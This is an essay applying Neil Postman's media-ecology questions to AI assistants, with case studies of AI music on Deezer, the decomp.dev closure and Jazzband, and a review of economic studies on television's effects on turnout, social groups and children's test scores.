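# Postman's Three Questions About New Media, Applied to AI Assistants

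## Postman's three questions and where they come from

Neil Postman (1931–2003) was an American critic of media and education who spent most of his career at New York University. He is best known for *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), an attack on what television had done to public discussion in the United States. The book rests on a broader belief that a new communication technology changes the people who live with it, and that whoever studies the technology should say whether those people are better or worse off. Three questions now summarize this belief. What are the moral implications of the bargain? Are the consequences more humanistic or antihumanistic? Does society gain more than it loses?

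Postman had television in mind, and later the personal computer. An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions, writes, advises and carries out tasks at a user's request. Unlike television, it composes what it tells people. Whether the three questions suit such a system depends partly on what Postman meant by a medium and partly on how much of the questions is his own.

### Postman and his programme

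Postman taught English in New York City in the 1950s. As a graduate student at Teachers College he heard a guest lecture by Marshall McLuhan, then an obscure professor of English at the University of Toronto and later famous for the slogan "the medium is the message". In a 1995 interview, available online as *Full-Stack Media Ecology*, Postman remembered an unlit cigar and a series of sweeping claims that McLuhan did not stop to defend. Many of the students disliked the lecture, but Postman and his friend Charles Weingartner loved it, and from about 1956 until McLuhan's death in 1980 Postman took every chance to hear him talk.

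McLuhan suggested the graduate programme that established Postman's reputation in the field. McLuhan thought he lacked the temperament for the bureaucracy of running such a programme in Toronto, and told Postman to start one in New York. *Foundations of Media Ecology* (2022), which contains a co-founder's account, dates the approval of the master's programme to January 1970 and of the doctorate to May 1971. About 23 doctoral students enrolled at the start, most of them with full-time jobs, and 13 finished.

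Postman's views on schooling changed a good deal over these years. In *Teaching as a Subversive Activity* (1969), he and Weingartner argued that schools should train pupils to criticise their society. Ten years later, in *Teaching as a Conserving Activity*, he wanted the classroom to counterbalance television. Domine, a former doctoral student who argued with him about computers in schools, reports in *Vanessa Domine on Neil Postman* (2016) that he avoided computers, voice mail and fax machines whenever he could, and that some people called him a neo-Luddite. She thinks the label doesn't fit, and took his refusals as a symbolic protest against treating technological progress as moral progress.

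### What he meant by a medium

Postman introduced the term "media ecology" in 1968, in an address to the National Council of Teachers of English. Strate (2004), in *A Media Ecology Review*, quotes the disclaimer he added, "I am not inventing it. I am only naming it." Postman said that he took the phrase from a letter McLuhan had written to Clare Boothe Luce, though other accounts credit McLuhan's son Eric. Postman defined media ecology as "the study of media as environments". Someone who studies television this way cares more about how elections, classrooms and family evenings change once every house has a set than about whether last night's news was accurate.

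Writers use the word "medium" in several ways. McLuhan applied it to all human inventions, and *Understanding Media* (1964) has chapters on roads, clothing, money and clocks. Postman defined it more narrowly in 1985, writing that a technology is to a medium as the brain is to the mind. The technology is the physical apparatus, "merely a machine", and the medium is the use people make of it, along with the social and intellectual surroundings that develop around that use. On this account, a screen showing a car park to a security guard and a screen showing the evening news to a family are much the same technology but quite different media.

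Postman also wrote that a technology becomes a medium when it takes on a particular symbolic code, finds its place in a social setting, and works its way into economic and political life.

Postman's later definition of a medium differs slightly from his 1985 one. In June 2000 he gave the keynote at the first convention of the Media Ecology Association, "The Humanism of Media Ecology", and Kenyon (2005) reproduces a long passage from it in *media ecology*. Postman took the definition of a medium from school biology, the substance in a Petri dish in which a culture grows, and replaced "substance" with "technology". That makes the medium the technology itself. The 1985 definition is more useful for AI because it lets us judge how a technology is used rather than the machine itself. But Postman also argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that a technology's structure largely determines its uses, so the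 1985 definition doesn't imply that people are free to use a technology however they like.

### McLuhan's neutrality and Postman's answer

In the 1995 interview, Postman said he could not think of a book of his that he could have written without McLuhan. He took from McLuhan the question of whether the form of a medium affects our social relations, political ideas and habits of mind. He did not need McLuhan's answers, and thought some of them "just wrong". The two also disagreed about what a scholar should do after finding out how a medium works.

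In the keynote, Postman reported McLuhan's position that modern media are neither blessed nor cursed, only here. The phrase comes from the end of Stephen Vincent Benét's long poem *John Brown's Body*, where Benét writes about the Industrial Revolution, and McLuhan reminded Postman of the lines several times. McLuhan's reasoning was that a scholar who concentrates on whether television is good will see less of what it does. He was a Catholic who went to Mass almost every day, but he kept his faith out of his professional work for the same reason. *Media Ecology of Marshall McLuhan*, Em Griffin's chapter in the textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory*, quotes a letter in which McLuhan told the anthropologist Edward Hall that he left Christianity out "lest perception be diverted from structural processes" by sectarian feeling.

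Postman's reply was mostly about what he thought media ecology was for. He saw no point in studying media except "within a moral or ethical context". He told his audience in 2000 that he and his colleagues had been "a group of moralists" from the beginning, and that anyone who disagreed with him about the field's moral purpose was wrong.

Postman drew something like an argument for judging media from the name of his field, media ecology. He told his interviewer that ecology is the study of environments, including how they can be healthy and become toxic. A biologist who describes a lake choking on algae without saying whether the lake is in trouble has left something out. A follower of McLuhan could answer that the biologist should understand the lake first. A harder objection is that biologists roughly agree on what a sick lake looks like, but there is no such agreement about a sick culture.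 So Postman needed an account of cultural health, and in the keynote he offered four criteria: a medium's effect on rational thought, on democratic processes, on access to meaningful information and on our moral sense.

McLuhan wasn't always neutral either. Strate quotes the letter to Luce, in which McLuhan wrote that restricting the use of television "surely should be a part of a media ecology program". In a 1977 television interview, McLuhan explained media ecology as arranging media so that they support one another and don't cancel each other out. For example, he said, radio helps literacy more than television does. Such advice requires some idea of what is worth protecting. It seems fairest to read his neutrality as a rule to look first and judge later, and on that reading Postman was closer to him than the keynote suggests.

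### Whose words the three questions are

The wording of the three questions appears to be Griffin's. He writes that Postman's approach asks "What are the moral implications of this bargain?", "Are the consequences more ...", and whether "we, as a society, gain more than we lose" or the other way round. Griffin gives quotation marks and reference numbers to the sentences just before and after these, which are Postman's, but not to the questions, so he is most likely summarising Postman there.

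The summary is also fairly old. *Firstlook on McLuhan and Postman*, a 2006 blog post, reproduces an earlier version of the same chapter that includes the same three questions. In that version Griffin writes that Postman "believes" certain things, where the eighth edition has "believed", and he mentions *Survivor*, which first aired on American television in 2000. This suggests that he wrote the passage in the last three years of Postman's life, soon after the keynote, but the dating is a guess because textbook authors often write about the dead in the present tense.

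Nearly all of the vocabulary is Postman's. In *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, Postman (1998) called every technological change a "Faustian bargain" that gives something and takes something away. The weighing of gain against loss echoes his remark, quoted by Griffin, that a new technology "sometimes creates more than it destroys" and sometimes does the reverse. The pairing of humanistic with anti-humanistic consequences is in the keynote, where Postman observed that Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, two older critics of technology, could hardly write a word on the subject without conveying one or the other. Griffin added the set of three questions, while the list in the keynote is the four criteria.

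This limits how much a reader can infer from the exact wording. Postman probably didn't write the second question in this form, so anyone who wants to know what "humanistic" means there has to look at what he said elsewhere. Griffin also doesn't explain who "we" are in the third question, or what to do if the answers to the second and third conflict.

### The other lists

Several other sets of questions are attributed to Postman, and people confuse them. Griffin prints one set on the next page as Postman's defining legacy. It asks "What is the problem to which this technology is a solution?", whose problem it actually is, and what further problems using the technology will create. *A Tribute to Neil Postman* calls the first his most famous question. Domine gives the same three, adds "Am I using this technology? Or is this technology using me?", and cites Postman's *Building a Bridge to the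 Eighteenth Century* (1999).

That book has the fullest list, which runs to six:

1. What problem does the technology solve?
2. Whose problem is it?
3. Which people and institutions might the solution harm most?
4. What new problems might come from solving the old one?
5. What sort of people and institutions might gain special economic and political power?
6. What changes in language does the technology force on people, and what do they gain and lose by those changes?

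These six practical questions serve a different purpose from the three moral ones. A head teacher could go through the six before buying anything, and most of the answers would be names, forecasts and lists of likely losers. Griffin's short version includes the phrase "my using this technology", which implies that the person asking has a choice to make. The moral questions require judging what a technology does to a whole society. Somebody might answer all six practical questions and still not know whether society gains more than it loses, because they identify gains and losses without weighing them against each other.

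Postman's opening question is also an awkward fit for AI assistants. Software that records school attendance solves a specific problem, but an assistant isn't tied to any particular problem, and its users bring thousands of them, from tax forms to loneliness. The question makes more sense once someone has decided to offer the assistant to certain people for certain purposes.

### Deployment as a set of choices

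"Deployment" covers the decisions that put a model into use. A company decides whether to release a model, who gets access to it, and what price and minimum age to set. It also chooses the defaults, such as whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations, or whether it gives a pupil the finished answer or a hint. The company or its customers may build the model into a search engine, a word processor or a toy. These choices can change independently, and different people make them. The developer picks the general defaults, a software firm may override some of them, and a school can switch the assistant off entirely.

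Postman's distinction fits this arrangement fairly well. The model is the technology, and an assistant that a particular group uses in a particular way is the medium, or at least a candidate for one. The same model can power a homework helper for twelve-year-olds and a tool that lawyers use to search contracts, and there is no reason to expect the three questions to have the same answers for both.

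Postman would probably have distrusted this emphasis on choices. Griffin illustrates why with an episode from 2004, when the comedian Jon Stewart went on the debate programme *Crossfire* and told its hosts that they were hurting public discussion. Stewart wanted them to behave more responsibly, but on Griffin's account Postman believed that television panellists cannot respond seriously, however well they mean, because the medium turns everything into entertainment. Someone who thinks the same about AI assistants will expect better defaults and age limits to change very little.

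### Is an assistant a medium?

An AI assistant in everyday use easily meets Postman's three 1985 conditions for a medium. Its symbolic code is ordinary language in the form of conversation. It has found a place in offices, schools and bedrooms. Companies sell subscriptions to it and legislators argue about it, so it is also part of economic and political life.

One objection to calling an AI assistant a medium is that a medium carries messages from one person to another. A letter has a writer, and a television programme has producers who are responsible for it. An assistant's reply has no author in that sense, because the system composes it on the spot and usually nobody reads it before the user does. The assistant looks more like a participant in the conversation than a channel for it.

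But the objection relies on a picture of communication that media ecologists reject. In lecture slides on the field, Strate contrasts the standard view of communication as transport through a pipeline with the view of it as an environment, and quotes Postman's description of an environment as "a complex message system" that imposes certain ways of thinking and behaving on people. On this second view, a medium matters because of what it leads people to do and think and the roles it gives them, whether or not it carries messages. Just as television makes a person a viewer, an assistant makes a person an asker, someone who gets a fluent reply to whatever they can put into words. That role could shape habits even if no human being wrote the reply.

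The widest definition in the field comes from Christine Nystrom, Postman's colleague at New York University. Sternberg (2002), in *The Yin and Yang of Media Ecology*, quotes her description of a medium as "an ordered social and symbolic environment". Such an environment arranges people, objects, symbols and technologies within a culture, and the arrangement structures what participants think, feel and expect. For Nystrom, a school, a coffee shop and a study where a man sits reading are all media. She also says that a place becomes a different medium when people rearrange its use of time, space or technology. A classroom with an assistant in it would therefore be a different medium from the same classroom without one, however one classifies the assistant. But the definition is so broad that meeting it proves little.

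One of Postman's favourite arguments transfers less easily to AI assistants. He held that the form of a medium limits what it can say. Nobody can do philosophy in smoke signals, for example, because the puffs are too simple and the philosopher would run out of wood or blankets. Those limits are physical, whereas much of what an assistant will or won't say comes from its training and from instructions that its developer can rewrite. Some limits may still come from the form itself. For instance, an assistant almost always has a reply, while a library may not have the book. But finding these limits takes evidence about how people use assistants, because they can't be seen in the technology itself as they can with smoke.

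An assistant that cancels a subscription, edits a program or sends an e-mail does more than shape someone's thoughts with symbols. Postman's narrower definition barely covers such actions, but he applied his analysis more broadly. *Informing Ourselves*, for example, analyses the mechanical clock, which carries no one's message. Monks wanted the clock so they could pray at regular hours, and by the middle of the fourteenth century it had moved outside the monastery and was regulating the working day.

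The comparison fails at one point. A clock does the same thing for everyone, and people decide what to do about it. An assistant that carries out a task settles many details its user never sees, so the user goes from asking to something like supervising, and may or may not check the work. The word "medium" describes only part of such an assistant, and a word like "delegate" would describe the rest. Griffin's three questions still apply, since they concern the bargain that a new technology brings and never mention a medium. The keynote's four criteria refer to media throughout, so they fit an assistant that talks better than one that acts.

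## What a technology gives and what it displaces

Griffin's first question concerns the moral implications of "this bargain", and the bargain is the Faustian one that Postman described in Denver in March 1998. He offered his listeners five ideas, which he hoped would help them think about technology and religious faith. Three of the ideas deal with the bargain itself. Written out as separate claims, they come to this:

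1. Every technology gives something and takes something away.
2. The greater the wonders of a technology, the greater its bad consequences.
3. The gains and the losses fall on different people.
4. Technological change is ecological, meaning that a new technology alters the whole setting and doesn't just add one more item to it.
5. The change is largely irreversible.

The other two ideas were that every technology favours some ways of thinking over others, and that people come to treat their inventions as part of nature. Postman concluded that people should be aware of a new technology's effects when they adopt it and closely watch the businesses that sell it.

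None of the five claims is a moral one. Getting from "some people lose" to "something is wrong here" takes a further premise, perhaps that people shouldn't have to bear the losses from a bargain they had no say in. Postman left that premise unstated, and the comparison with Faust makes it easy to miss. Faust knew the terms, agreed to them and bore the loss himself, whereas someone whose trade or town changes because other people bought televisions bears a loss without having known or agreed to any terms.

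### The price of a wonder

Postman said that each advantage of a technology has a "corresponding disadvantage", though he allowed that the advantage may be well worth it. He meant more than that every technology takes something away, which is close to trivial if using up money or time counts, since everything does that.

Postman pairs the gains from printing with losses. He says it gave the Western world prose but made poetry exotic, and gave us inductive science but reduced religious feeling to superstition. Each pair is a large historical claim that he stated in a sentence and didn't argue for. A historian could reject all of these claims and still agree that printing had drawbacks.

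Postman's claim that a technology both gives and takes away is useful as advice to look for the effects people overlook. He thought "What will a new technology undo?" was a more important question than what it will do, because so few people ask it. He also warned critics against overlooking the benefits. *Technopoly* opens with Plato's story of Thamus, an Egyptian king who tells the god Theuth that his new invention, writing, will weaken people's memories and make them seem wise when they aren't. Postman agreed with the king about memory but faulted him for failing to imagine any benefit, and added that a wise critic starts by acknowledging a technology's successes.

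Educators have already applied this idea to generative AI. In their 2024 essay *The (Neil) Postman Always Rings Twice*, Mishra and Heath went through the ideas of the Denver talk one at a time and asked what schools might be giving up. One possibility was the struggle with unfamiliar material through which pupils learn. They said they didn't know what such a trade would mean, and Postman's premise couldn't have answered that, because it is only that people should expect some loss.

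The claim that a technology's bad consequences grow with its wonders is bolder, and Postman supported it only with examples: the car, which poisoned the air and choked the cities, modern medicine, and the printing press. All three are great technologies that also did great harm. To show that harm rises with benefit, he would have needed some minor technologies for comparison and a way to measure both harm and benefit. At the end of the talk he said instead, "the greater the technology, the greater the price". That is easier to believe, since something that reaches a billion people will have more effects of every kind than something that reaches a thousand. But it doesn't follow that anything wonderful must also have done great damage.

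Vaccines are a hard case for Postman. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, a modelling study of the World Health Organization's immunisation programme, compares the past fifty years with a scenario in which nobody was vaccinated against the 14 diseases it covers. It estimates that vaccination has prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, 146 million of them among children under five, and accounts for 40% of the fall in infant mortality worldwide. Each death prevented gained an average of 66 years of full health. The study doesn't estimate the drawbacks of vaccination, but the familiar ones (side effects, expense, nurses' time) are far smaller than these benefits.

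A defender of Postman's rule might look for a subtler drawback, and Postman quoted one in *Technopoly*. Freud had asked what use it was to save infants when this obliged couples to have fewer children and spoiled their sexual lives. Postman called this a rather depressing line and said that he too would reply that hygiene and the telephone have made life longer and more agreeable. So he doesn't seem to have believed his rule in the case where it most needed defending. A defender could always say that the real drawback of vaccines hasn't shown up yet, but then no evidence could count against the rule.

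The rule does hold for some technologies, where a mechanism links the size of the benefit to the size of the danger. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called nuclear energy a Faustian bargain in 1971, long before Postman's talk. In *Reflections on Chernobyl*, Weinberg (1986) wrote that the bargain requires "extraordinary technical vigilance" for as long as people want the energy. The chance of an accident from a lapse was small when there were few reactors, and it grew as more were built. Anyone who thinks better AI assistants must do society more harm needs a similar mechanism. One candidate is that people check a good assistant's work less than a bad one's, so its rarer mistakes get further, and researchers can test that.

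### Who pays, and for how long

Postman was more convincing when he said that gains and losses fall on different people. Luther's followers welcomed the printed Bible, but the Catholic hierarchy did not. This uneven distribution is also the main reason the bargain is a moral matter. If the same person gained and lost, they could decide whether the trade was worth it, as with any purchase.

Postman divided people into winners and losers too crudely. He listed steelworkers, bakers, dentists and musicians as losers in the computer revolution, because computers had exposed their private affairs to large institutions and buried them in junk mail. But a baker can lose some privacy to computers and also get a faster diagnosis from a hospital that uses them. Likewise, a translator can lose work to AI assistants and also use one to contest a parking fine. Losses at work need to be assessed separately,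 but the assessment would have to include what people like these gain as well as what they lose. Postman's forecasts of who would lose were also shaky. In *Informing Ourselves to Death*, a 1990 speech to German computer scientists, he said that television would probably make schoolteachers obsolete in the long run, but by 1998 he had softened this to "may".

Postman used two analogies for his claim that technological change is ecological, and they don't quite agree. In *Technopoly* he asked readers to imagine a habitat without its caterpillars. In a later talk in Denver he described a drop of red dye that colours every molecule in a beaker of clear water. The dye suggests that a new technology affects everyone in the same way, which contradicts his remark earlier in the talk that some people are not affected at all. The caterpillar analogy is better because, without caterpillars, the birds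 that ate them go hungry, the leaves do well, and the rocks stay as they were. An investigator can trace such effects and find out where they stop.

Studies that compare pupils who use AI assistants with pupils who don't can miss changes that affect both groups. Suppose that half the pupils in a class write their essays with an assistant and half without, and the two groups learn equally well. If the teacher could no longer tell who wrote what and had stopped setting essays for everyone, the comparison would miss the most important change. Postman went further and called such comparisons a diversion. That seems unfair, because whether pupils learn mathematics better with a computer is part of what the technology gives, and we need to know that to judge whether it is worth what it displaces.

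In Denver, Postman gave the claim of irreversibility half a sentence and no argument. His closest support for it is the idea that technologies become "mythic". He said that if someone proposed broadcasting television only from five in the afternoon until eleven at night, the average American would find the idea ridiculous, as if it were a plan to make the sun rise later. This explains why people don't try to change a technology, but it doesn't show that they can't. Governments removed lead from petrol, for example, without taking cars off the road.

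Some losses are much harder to undo than others. A company can change a default setting in an afternoon, but people can revive a craft only if somebody can still teach it. Decisions about a new assistant are therefore a problem of timing as much as of morals, because people have to allow for losses that are hard to undo before the effects are visible.

### What displacement is

Postman's "undo" covers many kinds of trouble. "Displacement" is a more exact word for the kind he cared about, which is the loss or shrinking of an activity, skill, institution or standard because a technology has taken its place.

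A technology displaces something only when it takes the place of something people actually had. Many of the bad things that happen with AI assistants are therefore not displacement. If an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and someone takes it, that is a harm, but nothing has lost its place. If a swindler writes letters with an assistant, that is misuse, and it ends when the swindler stops. An opportunity cost is the best thing a person could have done instead with the same time or money, so unlike something displaced, it may never have existed, like a novel somebody didn't write.

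Displacement can also be welcome. Printing displaced the copying of books by hand, along with the errors that copyists introduced with each new copy. So we can't tell whether a displacement is good or bad until we know what the lost thing was worth and to whom.

The easiest kind of displacement to see is the loss of an activity. Someone who used to ring their mother for recipes asks an assistant instead, and the calls stop. A skill can outlast the activity for years, since people who let an assistant draft their letters don't immediately forget how to write one. When a skill does disappear, it may be through disuse or because people no longer admire it. Postman's example of the second cause was King Solomon, whose reputation for wisdom rested partly on knowing 3,000 proverbs. In a culture with writing, Postman said, such a feat looks like a waste of time.

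A technology can also displace an institution by drawing away the people the institution needs to keep going. Postman worried about schools for this reason. He saw them as an invention of the printing press whose survival depended on the printed word.

The loss of a standard is the hardest loss to notice because people keep using the same word for it. Thamus expected people to confuse remembering with looking things up, and to go on calling both "memory". Postman's modern example was the standardised test. He thought the test developers in Princeton, New Jersey, had changed what Americans mean by learning, and that schools had then rebuilt the curriculum around the tests. Losing a standard makes it hard to weigh gains against losses, since people will judge the change by the new standard. If "well written" came to mean "reads like an assistant's prose", people using that standard would not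 conclude that assistants had made writing worse.

### Which losses come with the machine

Postman tended to treat a technology's effects as a package. Once a culture admits a technology, he wrote in *Technopoly*, "it plays out its hand". Three Google researchers, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), offer a way to separate these effects in *AI is (not) the new*. They call a consequence structural if the technology's mechanism produces it, and contingent if it depends on institutions and on choices that remain open.

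Their example is the printing press, which was also Postman's favourite. The press could produce thousands of identical copies, and one structural consequence was that texts no longer changed gradually through hand-copying. Postman used the break-up of the Catholic Church to show what printing did to Europe, but in their view it was contingent, because it also took movements to translate the Bible into everyday languages and local princes willing to protect the reformers.

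Qadri and colleagues sort a technology's consequences by asking where in human practice it acts, by what principle it works there, and through what mechanism. Its effects depend greatly on where it acts. The telegraph shortened the time between an event and the news of it, and it also reorganised commodity trading and made modern financial speculation possible. For generative AI, the main structural loss the researchers identify is that an answer no longer shows where its contents came from, because the model blends its sources before it produces a word. They don't think that adding citations afterwards can fully restore the link between an answer and its sources.

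Distinguishing structural from contingent losses improves the first question by showing what there is to argue about. When a loss is structural, the moral choice is whether to adopt the technology for that purpose at all. A contingent loss results from a price or default that someone could have set differently, so it makes sense to ask them why they didn't. The next two cases show how different the outcomes can be.

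But the distinction between structural and contingent consequences isn't always clear. The researchers define structural consequences in one place as those that a technology cannot operate without "making possible", and on that wording the split in the Church would count as structural too, since the press did make it possible. They must therefore need their stricter wording, "produced by the mechanism itself". They admit that their own cases are open to dispute. For instance, nobody can trace a model's answer back through its training, but this might be a necessary result of the statistics or the result of companies declining to publish their data and pay for better inspection tools. They also warn that a loss that was contingent when a product came out may be very difficult to reverse once schools and offices have arranged themselves around the product.

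### AI music on Deezer

Figures on AI music from the streaming service Deezer are a good test of when a large amount of new material displaces the old, although the songs come from specialised generators such as Suno and Udio rather than general-purpose assistants. In an October company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reported nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that bots were playing the songs to collect royalties. If that fraud rate still held, real listening to these tracks would make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

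The supply changed enormously, but listening hardly did. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because the upload figure is a share of one day's new songs, while the streaming figure is a share of listening across the whole catalogue, where a new song by an unknown human band also has to compete with decades of older music. It would be fairer to compare AI tracks with other new releases.

The low share of streams going to AI music also doesn't mean that listeners simply don't want it. Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and it had removed more than 42 million of them by August 2026. In *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), an announcement from April, Deezer credited its own measures for the low share. The company has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it licenses its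 detection software to others. But in June Deezer (2026) reported that 43% of people switching to it from other services already had AI tracks in their playlists. A single song would be enough to count, so the figure doesn't show how much they listened to AI music, but it suggests that some of it reaches listeners on services without Deezer's rules. Listeners are unlikely to be filtering it out themselves, since 97% of people in a Deezer survey couldn't pick out the AI songs in a blind test.

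A music generator, by its nature, can produce unlimited numbers of cheap songs. Whether those songs displace what people already listen to seems to depend largely on circumstances, and Deezer made choices that helped prevent this on its platform.

Musicians can still lose money. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of total streams. Suppose a singer has 1 million of a service's 100 million streams and so earns 1% of the royalties. If bots play AI songs another 3 million times, the singer's share drops to about 0.97%, even though no listeners have left. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments, which protects its artists from most of this. The singer's loss comes from misuse, so someone who looked only for displacement might miss it.

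### The closing of decomp.dev

Decompilation means working backwards from a finished video game to readable source code. Speedrunners use the code to hunt for glitches, modders use it to change the game, and archivists want to recover code that might otherwise disappear. Decompiling a single game by hand could take a team of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev tracked dozens of these projects. A percentage meter rose slowly towards 100 as volunteers recreated each function, according to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*.

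In October 2026 the site's creator, Luke Street, who goes by "encounter", announced that he was winding it down. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Street as saying that recent models such as GPT-6-Astra can speed up the work significantly when skilled people guide them and review the code. Street objected to how other people used them. Some copied unfinished projects and "finished" them with AI, even against the wishes of the teams that had started them. Others rushed out barely working versions for modern computers while the volunteers were still decompiling the game.

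The headlines overstated the closure of decomp.dev. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site has switched off its public index and refuses new entries, but existing projects keep their pages and historical data. The evidence that the community is broken comes mostly from one administrator in the week of his decision, and nobody seems to have counted how many volunteers have left. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) describes a community divided over whether AI is good for the work.

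Even so, the case involves several kinds of displacement. The activity continues, faster than before. Part of an institution has gone, because Street, a hobbyist working alone, couldn't police standards across hundreds of projects. The skill is at risk wherever somebody gets a working game without learning how its code works. A standard has also slipped in the way Postman described. According to Street, YouTubers and a Reddit forum now use "decomp" to mean any version of an old game that runs on a PC, whereas the volunteers always used it to mean research into how the game was made.

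The percentage meter has a similar history. Street built it to turn the work into a game, and it kept people motivated when every fraction of a percent took effort. He wrote that it became a "hollow numbers game" once AI could raise the number without that effort. Part of this loss depended on the site's design, since a site that recorded who understood and reviewed the code might have held up better than one that displayed a score.

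A second group that closed in 2026, Jazzband, was a collective that maintained open-source software. Anyone could join, and every member could change the code. Willison (2026) quotes its founder, Jannis Leidel, who wrote that only one in ten AI-generated contributions now meets a project's standards and that a flood of them had made open membership unsafe. Nothing replaced Jazzband, and no AI system does its job better than it did. By the strict definition, AI harmed Jazzband rather than displacing it, though Postman would surely have counted this among the things a technology undoes.

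The first question is hard to answer neatly for decomp.dev. People who wanted to play an old game on a new computer gained, even if some of the versions barely work, and the volunteers bore most of the loss. But the volunteers had published their code so that anyone could build on it, and the people who copied their projects did so. Street says the copiers skipped steps that people who publish code openly had never needed to require, such as asking the original team first and making an effort to understand the code.

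## How Postman's verdict on television has held up

Television is a better test of Postman's way of judging a technology than the case of the decomp.dev volunteers, because it is too early to say what they have lost for good. Postman wrote a book about television, most American homes have had a set since the mid-1950s, and economists have measured some of its effects.

### The argument of *Amusing Ourselves to Death*

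The sociologist Elwell's *Neil Postman On Media & Sociocultural Change* goes through Postman's 1985 book with page references. The book starts from the claim that a medium makes demands on its users. A printed page contains little except sentences, and most of them assert something a reader can dispute, so writers have to put their claims in order and readers have to follow them. Postman thought that a public raised on print could follow long arguments even when it heard them aloud. His main example was the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, where crowds listened for hours to two candidates for a Senate seat, although the state legislature would choose the winner.

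Postman thought the decline began with the telegraph, which favoured speed and novelty over relevance and filled newspapers with unconnected events from far away. Photography added pictures, and television brought moving pictures with sound into the home. Television programmes have to keep people watching, so everything on television has to entertain, including news, religion and politics. Because every subject ends up on television, people start to expect amusement everywhere else, including from teachers and political candidates. Postman wrote that someone who has seen a million commercials might well believe that "argument is in bad taste".

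Postman concluded that television degrades public discussion whatever its programmes say. He worried about its serious programmes more than its junk, which he thought harmless. One of his main targets was *Sesame Street*, which he thought taught children to like school only when school resembled *Sesame Street*. If he was right, replacing bad programmes with good ones should help very little.

Elwell calls Postman's evidence that television trivialised American institutions "overwhelming". But the evidence is mostly examples, and Postman compared a famous high point of the print age with ordinary evening television.

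### Why it was hard to check

Comparing people who watch a lot of television with people who watch little reveals little about television's effects, because the two groups differ in other ways. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) shows how misleading such comparisons can be, using American school data from 1965. Pupils who watched more television did better on tests when the comparison adjusted for family background but not wealth, and worse when it adjusted for wealth but not family background.

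A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a situation in which something close to chance decided who got the technology and when. The spread of television in the United States was one such situation. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, and the regulator froze new licences from September 1948 to April 1952 because neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. Some places therefore got television ten years before others. A station's signal also carried about 100 miles, so a farming county could get television early because it was near a big city.

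### Elections and village meetings

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used these accidents to compare how turnout changed in counties that got television early and late. Television lowered turnout in off-year elections, the congressional elections held between presidential ones, by about 2 percentage points per decade. That accounts for roughly half of the fall in off-year turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was about a third as large, and he couldn't distinguish it from zero. His estimates of the total off-year loss by 1970 range from 4.1 to 9.5 points, depending on the model.

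Gentzkow's explanation is that television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news. In the 1950s a national evening newscast lasted fifteen minutes, and its text would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Television gave local races even less attention. In a 1952 survey, people who had voted for a House candidate were 34 percentage points less likely to correctly name a candidate in the race if their county had television.

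Postman was right that television displaced print and that public life suffered for it, but his explanation holds up less well. He objected to what television did to the politics it covered, which suggests that presidential campaigns should have suffered most, but television reduced turnout most in the elections it mostly ignored. Turnout is a crude measure, though. People can vote after watching nothing but commercials, so campaigns may have become sillier without any effect on turnout.

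Radio also fits Postman's argument poorly. He grouped it with television among the electronic media that were replacing print, but Gentzkow cites research showing that radio raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s. One reason he suggests is that people could read a newspaper while listening. In Norway, state television seems to have had the opposite effect from American television. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) studies its spread in the 1960s and 1970s, when geography largely determined which municipalities got a signal first, and concludes that public broadcasting can increase political participation.

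The nearest thing to a measure of television's effect on the quality of public discussion comes from Indonesia. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, studied about 600 villages in Java, where mountains block the signal to some villages and not to others. Each extra channel a village could receive added about 14 minutes a day of television and radio. It was also associated with about 7% fewer social groups, such as savings clubs and neighbourhood associations, and with less trust in other people. Nationally, people also took part in fewer groups after private television arrived in the 1990s.

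All the villages in the Java survey were building a road with public money, and each had to hold open meetings about the spending. Olken's team attended the meetings, and engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much money had gone missing. Fewer people came to the meetings where television reception was better, but the discussion did not measurably suffer. Just as many people spoke, they were just as likely to discuss corruption, and no more money disappeared. The test is limited because nearly every village already had some television, so Olken was measuring the effect of more channels. Village meetings about a road are also very different from national debates.

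### Children and their programmes

Postman believed that television kept children from reading and left them without the self-discipline that difficult material requires. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested part of this using the test scores of more than 300,000 American pupils who were in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965. In a town that got television in 1954, the sixth-graders had grown up with it, but the twelfth-graders had spent their early childhood without it. They compared the score gaps between grades in such towns with those in towns that got television earlier.

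An extra year of television before school raised average test scores in adolescence by only about 0.02 standard deviations, and the data rule out harm of more than about 0.03. By comparison, the Perry project, a well-known preschool programme for poor children, raised scores by about 0.25 standard deviations per year. Television helped most where parents were least likely to read to their children, adding about 0.09 a year. Children whose parents read to them most may have lost a little, though that estimate could be due to chance. The researchers attribute this difference to what television replaces. Television is a poor substitute for being read to, but it can teach English words to a child whose family speaks another language.

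This undercuts the idea that television itself damages young minds, but much of Postman's claim could still be true. Nearly all of these pupils had television at home by 1965, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of watching at school age. It would also miss any change that affected every pupil, such as teachers making their lessons more amusing. The one result in Postman's favour was that pupils with more early television read slightly fewer books in the summer, though the evidence for this is weak.

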